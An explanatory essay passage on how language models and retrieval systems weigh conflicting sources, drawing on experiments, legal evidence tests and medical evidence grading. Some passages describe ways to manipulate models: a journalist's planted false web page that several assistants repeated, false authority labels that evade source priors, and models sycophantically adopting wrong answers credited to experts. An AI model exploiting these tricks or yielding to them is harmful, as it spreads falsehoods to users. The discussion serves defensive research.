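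All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked as having none. They generally ranked government agencies highest, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation over those with a small one, and accounts with many followers over those with few. The circulation effect disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figures as article numbers, so the models were not simply favouring large numbers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

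Part of this ranking is sensible, because a civil registry is a good place to look up a date of birth. But Schuster and colleagues matched the agencies to the subject, so their experiment cannot show whether a model would also favour an agency unrelated to the question.

An operator can't reliably discover these preferences by asking the model. When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models gave answers that significantly reversed the preferences shown in their behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Two models favoured younger people's claims over older people's in the experiment but rated older people as more credible when asked.

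A model given two contradictory records and no way to check either could reasonably decline to answer. The researchers offered this option in a separate test, but most models rarely chose it. Before the sources were named, eight of the 13 models gave declining an average probability below 10%, and the highest average was 59%.

### What repetition does

Schuster and colleagues then gave the models conflicting tables from a government agency and a social media user, showing the user's table twice under the same username. Every model switched to the repeated claim, and the average preference moved by 30 points. Using two tables from two different accounts moved it by 34 points. But putting both accounts' names above a single table moved it by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the agency's table.

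The models therefore responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many people endorsed it. A system that retrieves several reprints of one press release shows the model the same claim several times, even though the copies add no evidence.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers copied Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained the copy on conflicts in which one table appeared twice, so that it would give the same answers as the original model gave when it saw each table once. They also told the trained model to consider the sources' credibility.

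This training cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6 in conflicts between a government agency and an unnamed source. It also weakened the model's preference for the government, from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the government agency conflicted with social media users, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, while the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1. The training examples contained only newspapers and private individuals, so the reduction in the repetition effect carried over to other kinds of source. However, the result covers only one small model and tidy tables. Deleting duplicates from the input would have worked there too, as the researchers acknowledge, though it is harder to tell which pages are copies on the web.

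The whole experiment has similar limits. The largest model had 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the facts were equally plausible by design, and the models had to choose an answer without reasoning first.

### Recognising the better source and following it

Not all newer models react to repetition this way. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models, including several large commercial ones, on 500 fictional scenarios. In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about where an object is or whether someone has permission to do something, and the text describes how often each has been right before.

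In the main test, one observer had been right 7 times out of 8 and the other 4 times. With two possible answers to each question, the second observer did no better than chance, so a careful reader would side with the first if nothing else separated them. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how often the model's choice changed to match. A score of 100 means the model always sided with the better record, and 0 means the swap made no difference overall.

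Other tests measured what happened when a report appeared twice, and when a second report came from a separate observation instead of passing on the same one. This table gives the effects in percentage points for five of the models:

| Model | Records swapped | Same report repeated | Separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | −23.0 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | −2.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 17.3 | 27.0 |
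| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | −7.0 | 20.0 |

Repeating a report had a large positive effect only on Claude Opus 4.7, and it had a negative effect on GPT-6 Sol. All five models responded more strongly to a separate observation than to a repeated report, so the reversal that Schuster and colleagues found is not a fixed trait of language models. But the scenarios stated which reports came from the same observation. Web pages seldom do, so in practice these models might still mistake copies for independent support.

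The column for swapped records is more surprising. When the researchers asked which observer had the better record, all five models were right at least 98% of the time. Yet Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice when the records were swapped, and GPT-5.4 rarely did. A model can evidently identify the more reliable source without using that information in its answer. Testing whether a model can rate sources is easier, but it does not establish that the ratings affect its answers.

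These scenarios were fictional, so the models had no prior knowledge that could conflict with the documents. With real facts, small models tend to follow the document. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small models passages that contradicted the models' earlier answers from memory. Llama-3.1-8B followed the passage 94% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 93%. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on facts they had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. False claims lowered the models' accuracy, and claims attributed to blogs, academic papers or famous news outlets lowered it more than claims attributed to friends.

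A source that sounds reliable can also mislead large commercial models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took exam questions that four such models (Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6) had answered correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. An answer returned by an official lookup tool was especially persuasive, but for most of the models it was nearly as persuasive when the user merely said the tool had returned it.

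This is a serious weakness for a system that reads the open web. Anyone can write "according to the World Health Organization" before a false claim, and a model that relies on those words will give the claim some of the organisation's authority.

Making models harder to sway does not solve the problem, because they also reject more corrections. In a further test, half the questions were ones the model had got wrong, and for those the added claim gave the right answer. Opus 5, which was much harder to mislead than Sonnet 5, accepted these corrections 21% of the time when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a reliable-sounding source. Sonnet 5 accepted them 78% and 98% of the time, respectively. When Shapira and colleagues told the models to defer less to users, the models accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources as well.

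### Authority against evidence

A source's prestige doesn't always match the strength of the evidence it cites. Qi and Lerman (2026) varied these separately in *Confident but Conflicted*. They asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then challenged each rating with a counterclaim. The counterclaim's source was an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a professor of epidemiology or the World Health Organization. Its evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people to a randomised trial of 8,200, giving 16 combinations of source and evidence.

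The clearest published measure of authority's effect covers the two weakest kinds of study. It is how often the professor or the WHO influenced the model more than the Reddit user or the dietitian did with the same study. Averaged over the 12 claims, this happened in 75% of comparisons for GPT-4o, 46% for Qwen3.5-9B, 40% for Grok-3 and 34% for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o was therefore influenced largely by authority, at least when the evidence was weak.

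For the other three, neither authority nor evidence explains the results well overall. Qi and Lerman did not publish a matching figure for evidence, but some of their results suggest that almost any challenge was enough to move these models. On claims about fasting, the keto diet and step counts, Grok-3 moved at least as far for the less authoritative sources as for the professor or the WHO. Llama-3.3-70B moved six points on a claim about stretching when a Reddit user cited the 24-person pilot. Six points is the full length of the scale, so the model can only have moved towards the counterclaim, although the paper's appendix calls this "backfire", meaning that the model hardened its view.

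The paper's main score, trust elasticity, needs care for a related reason. It divides the change in the rating by authority times evidence, each numbered from 1 to 4:

trust elasticity = shift towards the counterclaim / (authority × evidence)

A two-point shift scores 2.0 if the Reddit user cites the pilot, but only 0.125 if the WHO cites the large trial. Scores for clearly false claims, such as that childhood vaccines cause autism, were close to zero, and Qi and Lerman describe the models as immune to these claims. Yet according to their appendix, the WHO's name moved all four models one or two points towards accepting them, a shift that becomes a small score after the division.

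Some of this movement might be reasonable, because a replicated trial announced by the WHO would be a good reason to reconsider most health claims. Comparisons between the models are rough, since each model wrote its own counterclaims and some may have been more convincing than others. Newer models have replaced all four.

### Whether models can appraise a study

Responding to the words "randomised trial" takes much less skill than judging whether a trial was done well. Medical reviewers judge this with a standard procedure called RoB 2, from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews. They consider five possible sources of bias, such as faulty randomisation and missing data, and rate the trial's risk of bias as "low", "some concerns" or "high".

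Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, compared ChatGPT-o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, with a panel of three human reviewers on 50 trials. The model and the panel gave the same overall rating to 46% of the trials. If each had assigned its ratings at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 35%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.23.

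Human reviewers do not agree very well either, so the model's low score comes from comparison with an uncertain standard. Kappa was 0.36 between the panel's ratings and those in the reviews from which the trials came, and 0.56 among the panel's members. Expert raters reached 0.40 in *ROBoto2* (2025), a study of trials in child health. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports significant differences between Cochrane's published ratings and those that three experienced reviewers agreed on.

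An operator who excluded every trial the model rated as high risk would have removed only 5 of the 11 trials that the panel rated as high risk, and kept the other 6. The operator would also have excluded 12 other trials, of which the panel had rated 10 as "some concerns" and 2 as low risk.

Later models have done better on some tasks. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* compared GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human raters on 1,423 articles. Depending on the aspect of quality, agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.81 on another scale where 1 is perfect. It was generally lowest for sampling, data analysis and evidence that the study's measurements were valid, which are among the most important things for a gatekeeper to get right.

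In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, which covers research on microbes and cancer, GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models mostly rated items within one level of the experts' ratings on a five-level scale. This result is weaker than the title suggests because there were only 24 items, and if the experts chose the middle level, three of the five possible answers were within one level of it. GPT-5 tended to be stricter than the experts and the Gemini models more lenient, so the choice of model would affect which studies a system admitted.

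The leading models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than any of these and may appraise studies better. Even so, a model's agreement with reviewers doesn't show that its ratings identify the findings that later hold up.

### How this compares with the court tests

A model that favours government agencies and newspapers applies something like the general-acceptance test, but it chooses the relevant community by habit. The judges in *Frye* at least named physiology and psychology as the fields whose acceptance counted. The models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment ranked types of institution, probably because their training text reflects people's general trust in those institutions. That ranking doesn't show who has the expertise on a given question or how to respond when an agency changes its position. Favouring newspapers with more readers is closer to the market test that courts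 used before *Frye*.

A model that trusts a claim more because it is repeated follows neither the general acceptance test nor the reliability factors, since copying a claim adds no expert support or further testing. The New York court avoided this mistake in *Williams*.

Using track records, a simple kind of error rate, is the closest thing to the reliability-factor test. GPT-6 Sol followed them every time, but in the experiment the record appeared next to the claim. Ordinary web pages don't show how often their authors have been right, so somebody would have to compile those records before a model could use them.

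An operator's instructions can also change how models weigh sources. Zhang and colleagues repeated the swapped-records test on three open models after adding text to the prompt. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point to 26 when the prompt restated the relevant facts, and to 64 when it also organised them by source and included a rule for weighing evidence. For Qwen3.6-27B, the effect rose from 5 points to 14, and then to 65. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it stayed below 1 point throughout, although the same rule made the model respond more to whether reports were independent. An operator who writes a rule for sources therefore has to test whether their model follows it.

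## The two tests written as retrieval rules

Neither court test is specific enough for a program to run. A judge applying *Frye* decides case by case who belongs to the field, and a judge applying *Daubert* decides how much each factor matters. An operator who wants a model to weigh sources by either test has to make those decisions in advance and write them down as rules.

### General acceptance as a procedure

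For retrieved documents, the general-acceptance test becomes four steps:

1. Identify the fields whose experts could answer the question.
2. Find the bodies and publications that speak for those fields, such as specialist societies, guideline panels and recent systematic reviews.
3. Record whether each one accepts the claim, rejects it or has not considered it.
4. Admit or rank documents according to how widely those bodies accept what they say.

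Guidelines and reviews mostly state conclusions rather than endorse techniques, so a program that counts them is already close to Edward Cheng's consensus rule.

A language model can handle the first step for most questions. Assigning a question about herbal remedies and blood thinners to pharmacology, haematology and cardiology, for example, takes only general knowledge. But the program may choose the field named after the method, as courts did when they asked forensic dentists about bite marks. An operator can guard against this by also requiring support from at least one neighbouring field.

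People should probably draw up the list of bodies for the second step, because anyone can found an institute with an official-sounding name. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put a made-up claim on a personal web page, which mainstream AI assistants repeated as fact within a day. A fixed list of bodies stops that kind of attack, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

The count in the third step depends on which documents the program finds. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had five AI tools search for 102 relevant articles. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. Suppose 60 of the 102 articles had supported a claim and the other 42 had opposed it. A tool that found 36 supporting articles and 6 opposing ones would report 86% agreement, when the true figure was 59%.

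The count also depends on how the program defines the field. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure opinion among physicists who study high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at temperatures the conventional theory cannot explain. (This Cheng is an MIT researcher, not the law professor.) They collected 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. A language model scored each paper's support for nine rival explanations from 0 to 5, and 5,446 papers supported at least one.

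Support varied with the material and the period. The conventional explanation, in which atomic vibrations bind electrons into pairs, dominated the early decades, then lost support as physicists discovered new materials. Papers on copper-based materials formed the largest group, so totals for the whole field favor the explanations proposed for those materials. When the researchers varied their procedure on 50 papers, rewording the prompt changed little, while switching to another language model caused the largest disagreement. They consider the overall pattern robust, but nobody can check it against a right answer because physicists haven't settled the question.

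An operator has to specify the subfield, the period and the model before counting. Counting reviews and official positions is safer than counting papers, since a prolific laboratory would otherwise be counted once for every paper it published. The program should also keep "rejected" separate from "not considered", because a finding published last month has no acceptance yet, and that is not evidence against it.

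### Reliability factors as a procedure

The reliability-factor test starts from the document instead of the field. A program extracts five things about the claim and the work behind it:

| Factor | What the program extracts | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Whether anyone tested the claim, and against what comparison | Calling a study "controlled" when it had no proper control group |
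| Review | Where the work appeared, who checked it, any retraction | Paying a journal that accepts everything |
| Error or uncertainty | The margin of error, or how often the method is wrong | Reporting only the most favourable analysis |
| Standards | A plan registered in advance, a recognised protocol, open data | Registering a plan and then departing from it |
| Replication | Whether an independent team got the same result | Having close associates repeat the study |

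Language models can extract much of this from a paper, particularly if several models vote. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports that running one model five times gave at most 89.2% agreement with the benchmark, while a vote among five different models gave 93.3%. An operator can send the cases where the models disagree to a human expert.

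It is harder to decide whether a study is reported truthfully and whether it was good enough. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports that models matched Cochrane's overall bias ratings for only 57.5% to 70% of trials, depending on the version of the rating. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence for clinical claims, and they did no better than chance.

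A program can avoid some of these judgements by checking records that the author doesn't control, such as trial registries, journal indexes and lists of retractions. These checks are easy to automate and would catch a false claim of registration, but not invented data or a badly chosen comparison group.

Many documents contain no study. If a health agency's page has only three sentences of advice, for example, the program has to follow the references to the underlying research or give the page a middling score.

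*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for medical questions. The system gives each article 1 to 7 points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent. A language model then answers questions about randomisation, missing data, bias and blinding (whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment), which produces a reliability score. Another step scores how well the study's patients, treatment and outcome fit those in the question. The final ranking score is the square of the reliability score multiplied by the fit score, so doubling an article's reliability score raises its ranking score as much as quadrupling its fit score.

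The point for recency is questionable because researchers have had less time to repeat a new study, though it may correct an old one. The number of publication levels is also a matter of choice. *Med-R²* (2025), a similar system, has nine.

Sun and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 11.4 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama-3.0-8B, a small model that answered 44.0% of exam questions correctly with the selected articles and 32.6% with articles picked at random from the search results. It scored 38.7% with no relevant articles, so about half of the gain came from avoiding the harm caused by the random articles. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 64.3% with the selected articles, 60.3% with random ones and 62.1% with none. Filtering is evidently better than not filtering, but articles about settled exam questions add little for a model that has already learned the answers.

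### Multiplying similarity by a source prior

Either procedure can end in a source prior, the number by which the ranking program multiplies each document's similarity to the question.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested this kind of reranking on ten questions about five medical topics, including vaccine safety and antibiotic resistance. For each question, their system retrieved the 15 most similar documents, multiplied each document's similarity score by a prior for its source type, and kept the top five. They set the priors by judgement: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

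Good results rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but a result counted as "good" if it was on the right topic, whether or not it was true. A source's type does not indicate its topic, so the gain probably means that the relevant documents in this small collection tended to come from highly rated sources.

A second measure, the number of false documents in the top five results, bears more directly on trust. Ten of the 120 documents were false. The researchers had written them to resemble the questions and labelled them as users' posts or AI-generated text. On average, 1.6 of these appeared in the top five before reranking and 1.4 afterwards. The number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Every question still had at least one false document in its top five after reranking.

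The priors were low enough to produce better results than this. A user's false post with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.36, and a government page scores higher with a similarity just over 0.40. The most likely explanation is that the 15 candidates often included too few trustworthy pages that were even loosely on the topic. A bigger collection might therefore give better results, though it could also contain more false pages.

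The stated threat model covers only attacks from sources that the metadata identifies as unreliable. An attacker who can label a false page "peer-reviewed" escapes the penalty, and documents with such labels proved harder to suppress.

On four of the questions, the researchers varied the gap between the highest and lowest priors. The share of relevant results rose from 0.50 to 0.55 with a gap of 0.25, and to 0.80 with gaps of 0.65 and 0.89. Four questions are too few to establish the right gap, but small differences between priors may not change the ranking much.

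*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a system that estimates how reliable each source is, so an operator doesn't have to set priors by hand. The system then takes a vote in which reliable sources count for more. To estimate reliability, a program needs either questions with known answers, which give it a track record for each source, or agreement among the sources, which is a kind of general acceptance. Enough unreliable sources can still flood a weighted vote. Two sources with a weight of 0.9 outvote five with a weight of 0.3 (1.8 to 1.5) but lose to seven (2.1).

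*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses existing signals such as a page's search rank, and proves that its method resists attack under certain assumptions. But search rank is a doubtful measure of reliability, because site owners work hard to raise it.

### One question under both rules

Suppose someone asks whether a herbal remedy is safe to take with blood thinners, and the search returns five documents. A health agency's page and a specialist guideline both advise against the combination. In a new randomised trial with open data, patients who took the remedy bled no more often than those who took a placebo. A review funded by the manufacturer concludes that the remedy is safe, and a blogger recommends it.

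The priors below are illustrative, and no study supports these values. For acceptance, the trial gets 0.3 because researchers in the field haven't yet responded to it, while the funded review gets 0.7 because it appeared in a journal that specialists respect. For reliability, the agency gets 0.5 because its page gives advice without showing the evidence.

| Document | Similarity | Acceptance prior | Acceptance score | Reliability prior | Reliability score |
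|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency page | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Specialist guideline | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| New randomised trial | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Company-funded review | 0.88 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Blog | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Ranking by similarity alone would put the blog first and the guideline last. If only the top two documents reach the model, the acceptance priors select the agency page and the guideline, and the reader learns that experts advise against the combination. The reliability priors select the trial and the guideline, so the model has to report that patients in a recent trial did not bleed more, but specialists still advise against the remedy.

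The acceptance rule looks worse if it admits a third document. That document is the company-funded review, so the reader's only evidence that the remedy might be safe comes from its manufacturer, while the independent trial is still excluded.

Only a large change in the priors would alter the top two. Under the acceptance test, the trial's prior would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.85 before it overtook the guideline (0.72 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.85). Under the reliability test, the trial stays first as long as its prior is above about 0.75. The choice of test therefore matters more in this example than the exact numbers, though less extreme priors would produce smaller differences.

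### Rating a source and rating a claim

An author cannot improve a source prior by rewording a page. But if a generally sound document contains one false sentence, a system that relies on the prior will include that sentence in its answer along with the rest.

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rates individual statements instead. The system breaks each sentence into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "remedy; increases; bleeding". A language model gives each triple a credibility score before anyone asks a question. When a question arrives, the system combines credibility with relevance, keeps the best triples and links them into a chain of reasoning. Jiang and colleagues designed it for questions that require several facts from different documents, where one false fact can spoil every later step. It did better than existing methods on three sets of such questions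 to which they had added false information.

The drawback is that the model now has to judge whether a statement is credible. If it relies on what it learned in training, it may give a low score to a true discovery that contradicts older papers. A triple can also omit the conditions that made a statement true. For example, "Remedy; increases; bleeding" leaves out the dose and the kind of patient.

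A system could use both methods by narrowing thousands of documents to perhaps 15 with source priors, then checking the claims in those more closely. Neither method combines all the evidence on a claim, something medical reviewers have done systematically for years.

### How medicine grades evidence

GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, is a system for rating how certain medical evidence is. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) report in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* that more than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization. Reviewers gather the studies on one outcome of a treatment and rate them together as high, moderate, low or very low, rather than rating a journal, an institution or a single paper.

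Randomised trials start at high and other studies normally start at low, a convention that *Core GRADE 4*, a recent guide, retains. Reviewers then lower the rating by a level or more for any of five problems:

- flaws in how researchers carried out the studies
- unexplained conflict between their results
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question
- too few patients or events for a precise answer
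- signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished

Reviewers can raise the rating, usually for non-randomised studies, if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have worked against the finding. Ideally, two people rate the evidence separately, then agree on a rating and record their reasons.

Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a review of compression stockings on long flights, based on nine trials. The review found high-certainty evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots, but only low-certainty evidence that they reduce swelling, because the researchers measured swelling on an unvalidated scale and without blinding. A system that assigned the review a single prior would treat both claims as equally well supported.

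GRADE resembles the reliability-factor test, but neither peer review nor acceptance by experts is among the five problems it lists. In *GRADE*, Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008) object to treating "expert opinion" as a category of evidence, because interpreting any evidence takes judgement. They point out that for a decade organisations recommended hormone replacement to women after menopause because observational studies, with inconsistent results, had led them to believe it protected the heart. Randomised trials later found no protection and possibly some harm. Experts also took about ten years to recommend clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks after good trials had shown that the drugs saved lives.

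A general-acceptance rule would have ranked the wrong advice first in the hormone case and kept the right advice low in the other case. Guyatt and colleagues helped develop GRADE and chose these examples with hindsight, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often accepted advice is wrong. They do show that experts in a field can hold a firm view on weak evidence, and a program that only counts guidelines would not detect this.

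GRADE would also change the blood-thinner example. Suppose 12 of 400 patients bled seriously in each group. The estimated risk is the same with or without the remedy, but the 95% margin of error runs from less than half the risk to more than double. Reviewers would lower the rating for imprecision, even though the researchers ran the trial well. The prior of 0.9 describes the trial's quality, so a system that treats it as the certainty of "no extra bleeding" will mislead the reader.

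The guideline may also rest on very low quality evidence, perhaps a few case reports. Its advice could still be sensible. Guyatt and colleagues separate the quality of evidence from the strength of a recommendation, using the example of aspirin for children with chickenpox. Only observational studies link aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a serious illness, but paracetamol relieves pain about as well, so doctors can firmly recommend paracetamol instead. A retrieval system likewise needs to distinguish "does the remedy cause bleeding?" from "should I take it?".

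In GRADE, funding matters mainly as a sign of missing studies. Schünemann and colleagues cite 14 trials of flavonoids, a group of plant compounds, for haemorrhoids. The trials had only 1,432 patients in total and showed large benefits, and sponsors were heavily involved in most of them. That pattern raises the suspicion that trials with disappointing results went unpublished, which is a more specific reason for doubt than company funding alone. An operator who gives every funded review a prior of 0.3 treats both cases the same.

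Looking up an existing GRADE rating takes a system far less skill than appraising the studies. Where no rating exists, automated tools perform unevenly. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of such tools, describes one that scored 0.78 for detecting bias but only 0.31 for inconsistency between results, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Another tool was 97% accurate on imprecision, 90% on inconsistency and 73% on bias. The two tools' scores are not directly comparable, but imprecision is probably the easiest problem to automate because assessing it is largely arithmetic.

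The GRADE Working Group is building an official tool, GRADErater. According to Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled GRADE*, the tool applies written decision rules for each kind of problem under human supervision. The group is evaluating a first version and plans to add generative AI later. Because the rules are written down, a critic can see which one lowered a rating. *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision* proposes such a rule for distinguishing conflict between studies from a shortage of data.

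### Excluding, weighting and combining

An operator can use a rating to exclude a document or to lower its rank. When good documents are available, lowering the rank far enough has much the same effect as exclusion.

The difference is large when the search finds nothing good. If the blog is the only result, a weighting rule ranks it first however low its prior, because ranking only compares the retrieved documents. Under an exclusion rule, the model would receive nothing and could tell the reader that it found no reliable source. A weighting rule therefore also needs a minimum score. The minimum should apply to both the prior and the product. Otherwise, a page from a poor source may pass because it is very similar to the query, while a less similar page from a good source fails.

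The ranking program has to apply either rule for it to have much effect. When Einarsson and colleagues put a list of trusted domains in the prompt instead, the share of citations to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%.

The simplest way to combine the two tests is to average their priors. In the blood-thinner example, this ranks the guideline first at 0.68, the agency page second at 0.63 and the trial third at 0.51. It is reasonable to reward the document that does well on both tests, but a reader would also want to know whether a source averaging 0.6 is mediocre on both or, like the trial, excellent on one and unknown on the other. The average doesn't show this.

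With a threshold of 0.7 for each test, requiring a document to pass both would leave only the guideline. Requiring it to pass at least one would admit everything except the blog, including the company-funded review.

Sun and colleagues use acceptance and reliability in a less symmetrical way. Their system labels each article as supporting or opposing a possible answer, then calculates how much of the disagreement would disappear if it removed that article:

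share of disagreement removed = (disagreement with the article − disagreement without it) / disagreement with the article

Suppose four articles support an answer and one opposes it. Removing the opponent leaves no disagreement, so its share is 1, and the system drops it unless its reliability score exceeds a cutoff. If two articles support the answer and two oppose it, removing any one of them leaves the measure unchanged, and all four stay. The rule thus makes a lone dissenter prove its reliability, but does not pick a side when the articles are evenly split. (The system repeats this for each possible answer, and an article that passes for any of them stays in.)

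In a test with the small Llama model, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 38.7% without this step and to 40.0% without the reliability scores. It fell furthest, to 34.7%, without the step comparing the study's patients with the patient in the question. The test used only a few hundred questions, so the ranking of these three effects is uncertain. But the last result fits the Supreme Court's concern in *Joiner*, where sound studies of mice provided little evidence about an electrician.

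This way of measuring agreement would fail on the five documents in the example because it counts the blog and the company-funded review as much as the health agency. Three documents favour the remedy and two, the agency and the guideline, oppose it, so the agency and the guideline would look like the minority. Sun and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by searching only a medical research database, but a system that searches the web cannot.

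A better combination would take the accepted view from the field's recognised bodies and use the reliability factors to decide which dissenting documents to admit. A cutoff of 0.75 admits the trial, which has a prior of 0.9, but not the company-funded review or the blog. The model would then report that the agency and the specialists advise against the remedy, and that one trial found no extra bleeding but was too small to rule it out. An operator who set the cutoff at 0.95 would exclude the trial, and the reader would get the same answer as under general acceptance alone.

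## Approved source lists and the open web

Combining the court tests in this way requires someone to decide which bodies speak for a field and list them. Many organisations already keep such lists. Volunteers rate news outlets for Wikipedia, medical publishers sell AI answers drawn from their own articles, and some public services restrict a chatbot to an archive they have checked. The alternative is to let the system search the open web and rely on the model to choose sources well. Researchers in Iceland compared the two approaches on the same questions.

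### An archive against the web

Evrópuvefur is a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. As Iceland prepared for a referendum on whether to resume talks about joining, set for 29 August 2026, the service planned to use an AI system to answer questions. Einarsson and colleagues tested the system, which ran on Google's Gemini models, before its launch. They used a language model to write 287 questions based on the public debate, and two versions of the system answered each one. One version could use only about 670 articles from the service's archive, which specialists had written and editors had approved. The other searched the web.

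Five reviewers made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as factual accuracy, and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit. They flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed, or 35%. Of their 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. Their most common written complaints were that an outlet was partisan, that a page was an opinion piece, or that the answer should have cited the original document instead of a report about it. They flagged only about 10% of the citations, but the average web answer had nearly six, so many answers contained at least one flagged source.

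The archive's weakness was coverage. Its articles dated from 2011 to 2013, when Iceland was last negotiating with the EU, and the archive version answered the question in only 48.5% of evaluations, against 91.5% for the web version. Its failures were usually statements that the archive didn't contain enough information, which a public service should prefer to a guess. When the archive version answered, reviewers judged 87% of its answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% for the web version. That comparison is only suggestive, because the archive may have covered the easier questions.

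Reviewers flagged a source in 6% of the archive answers, but this can't be compared with the 35%. Editors had already vetted the archive, so reviewers could flag its articles only as out of date, not as untrustworthy.

The 35% figure also calls for some caution. The reviewers, whom Einarsson and colleagues call domain experts, were five social science students (three master's students, a doctoral student and an undergraduate) with a background in European affairs. Most answers had a single reviewer, and two reviewers each flagged a source in only six answers. The figure is therefore the share of web answers in which one informed reader objected to something. Some objections were weak, such as the comment that odd formatting is always a sign of unreliability.

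Einarsson and colleagues conclude that one cannot judge an answer's sources from how fluent and relevant it is. Answers with flagged sources scored slightly lower on readability, scope and freedom from invented facts, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. An ordinary reader would probably not notice them.

### Naming trusted sites in the prompt

The web version produced these results despite instructions to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Its prompt also listed nearly 100 domains to prefer, including EU institutions, Icelandic government offices and Reuters. The researchers ran the 287 questions with and without the list and found that it raised the share of citations to listed domains only from 12% to 21%.

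The list may have been partly at fault. It included an Irish fishing magazine but not RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, so each citation of RÚV counted as a failure to follow the list. Under "Reputable news outlets" it included the Irish branch of the European Movement, a pro-EU organisation, although the same prompt warned against using advocacy groups as evidence. The researchers had taken the list from a fact-checking site that a doctoral student built with the help of a language model. They acknowledge that the site's biases could have carried over.

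RÚV also shows how unstable a system's choice of sources can be. The 287 web answers in the main trial never cited it, yet in the prompt test the model cited it 50 times with the list and 50 times without. Both used the same model, questions and search tool. The known differences were that the test required citations in a fixed format and ran a few days apart from the main trial. The format may have determined whether the national broadcaster was cited, even though it isn't a policy on sources.

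An operator should therefore check which sources the system cites after every change, even a change of format. Enforcing a list in the ranking software would make it binding but reduce coverage, as the archive did. A reasonable compromise is to answer from the approved collection when it covers the question, and otherwise search more widely and tell the reader so. Among 179 questions that reviewers assessed in both versions, the web version answered 82 that the archive version did not, so the system would often need the wider search.

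### One false page

In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that falsely named him the champion hot-dog eater among technology journalists, and it fooled AI assistants within a day. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). A monitor of AI failures also lists the incident, as OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026).

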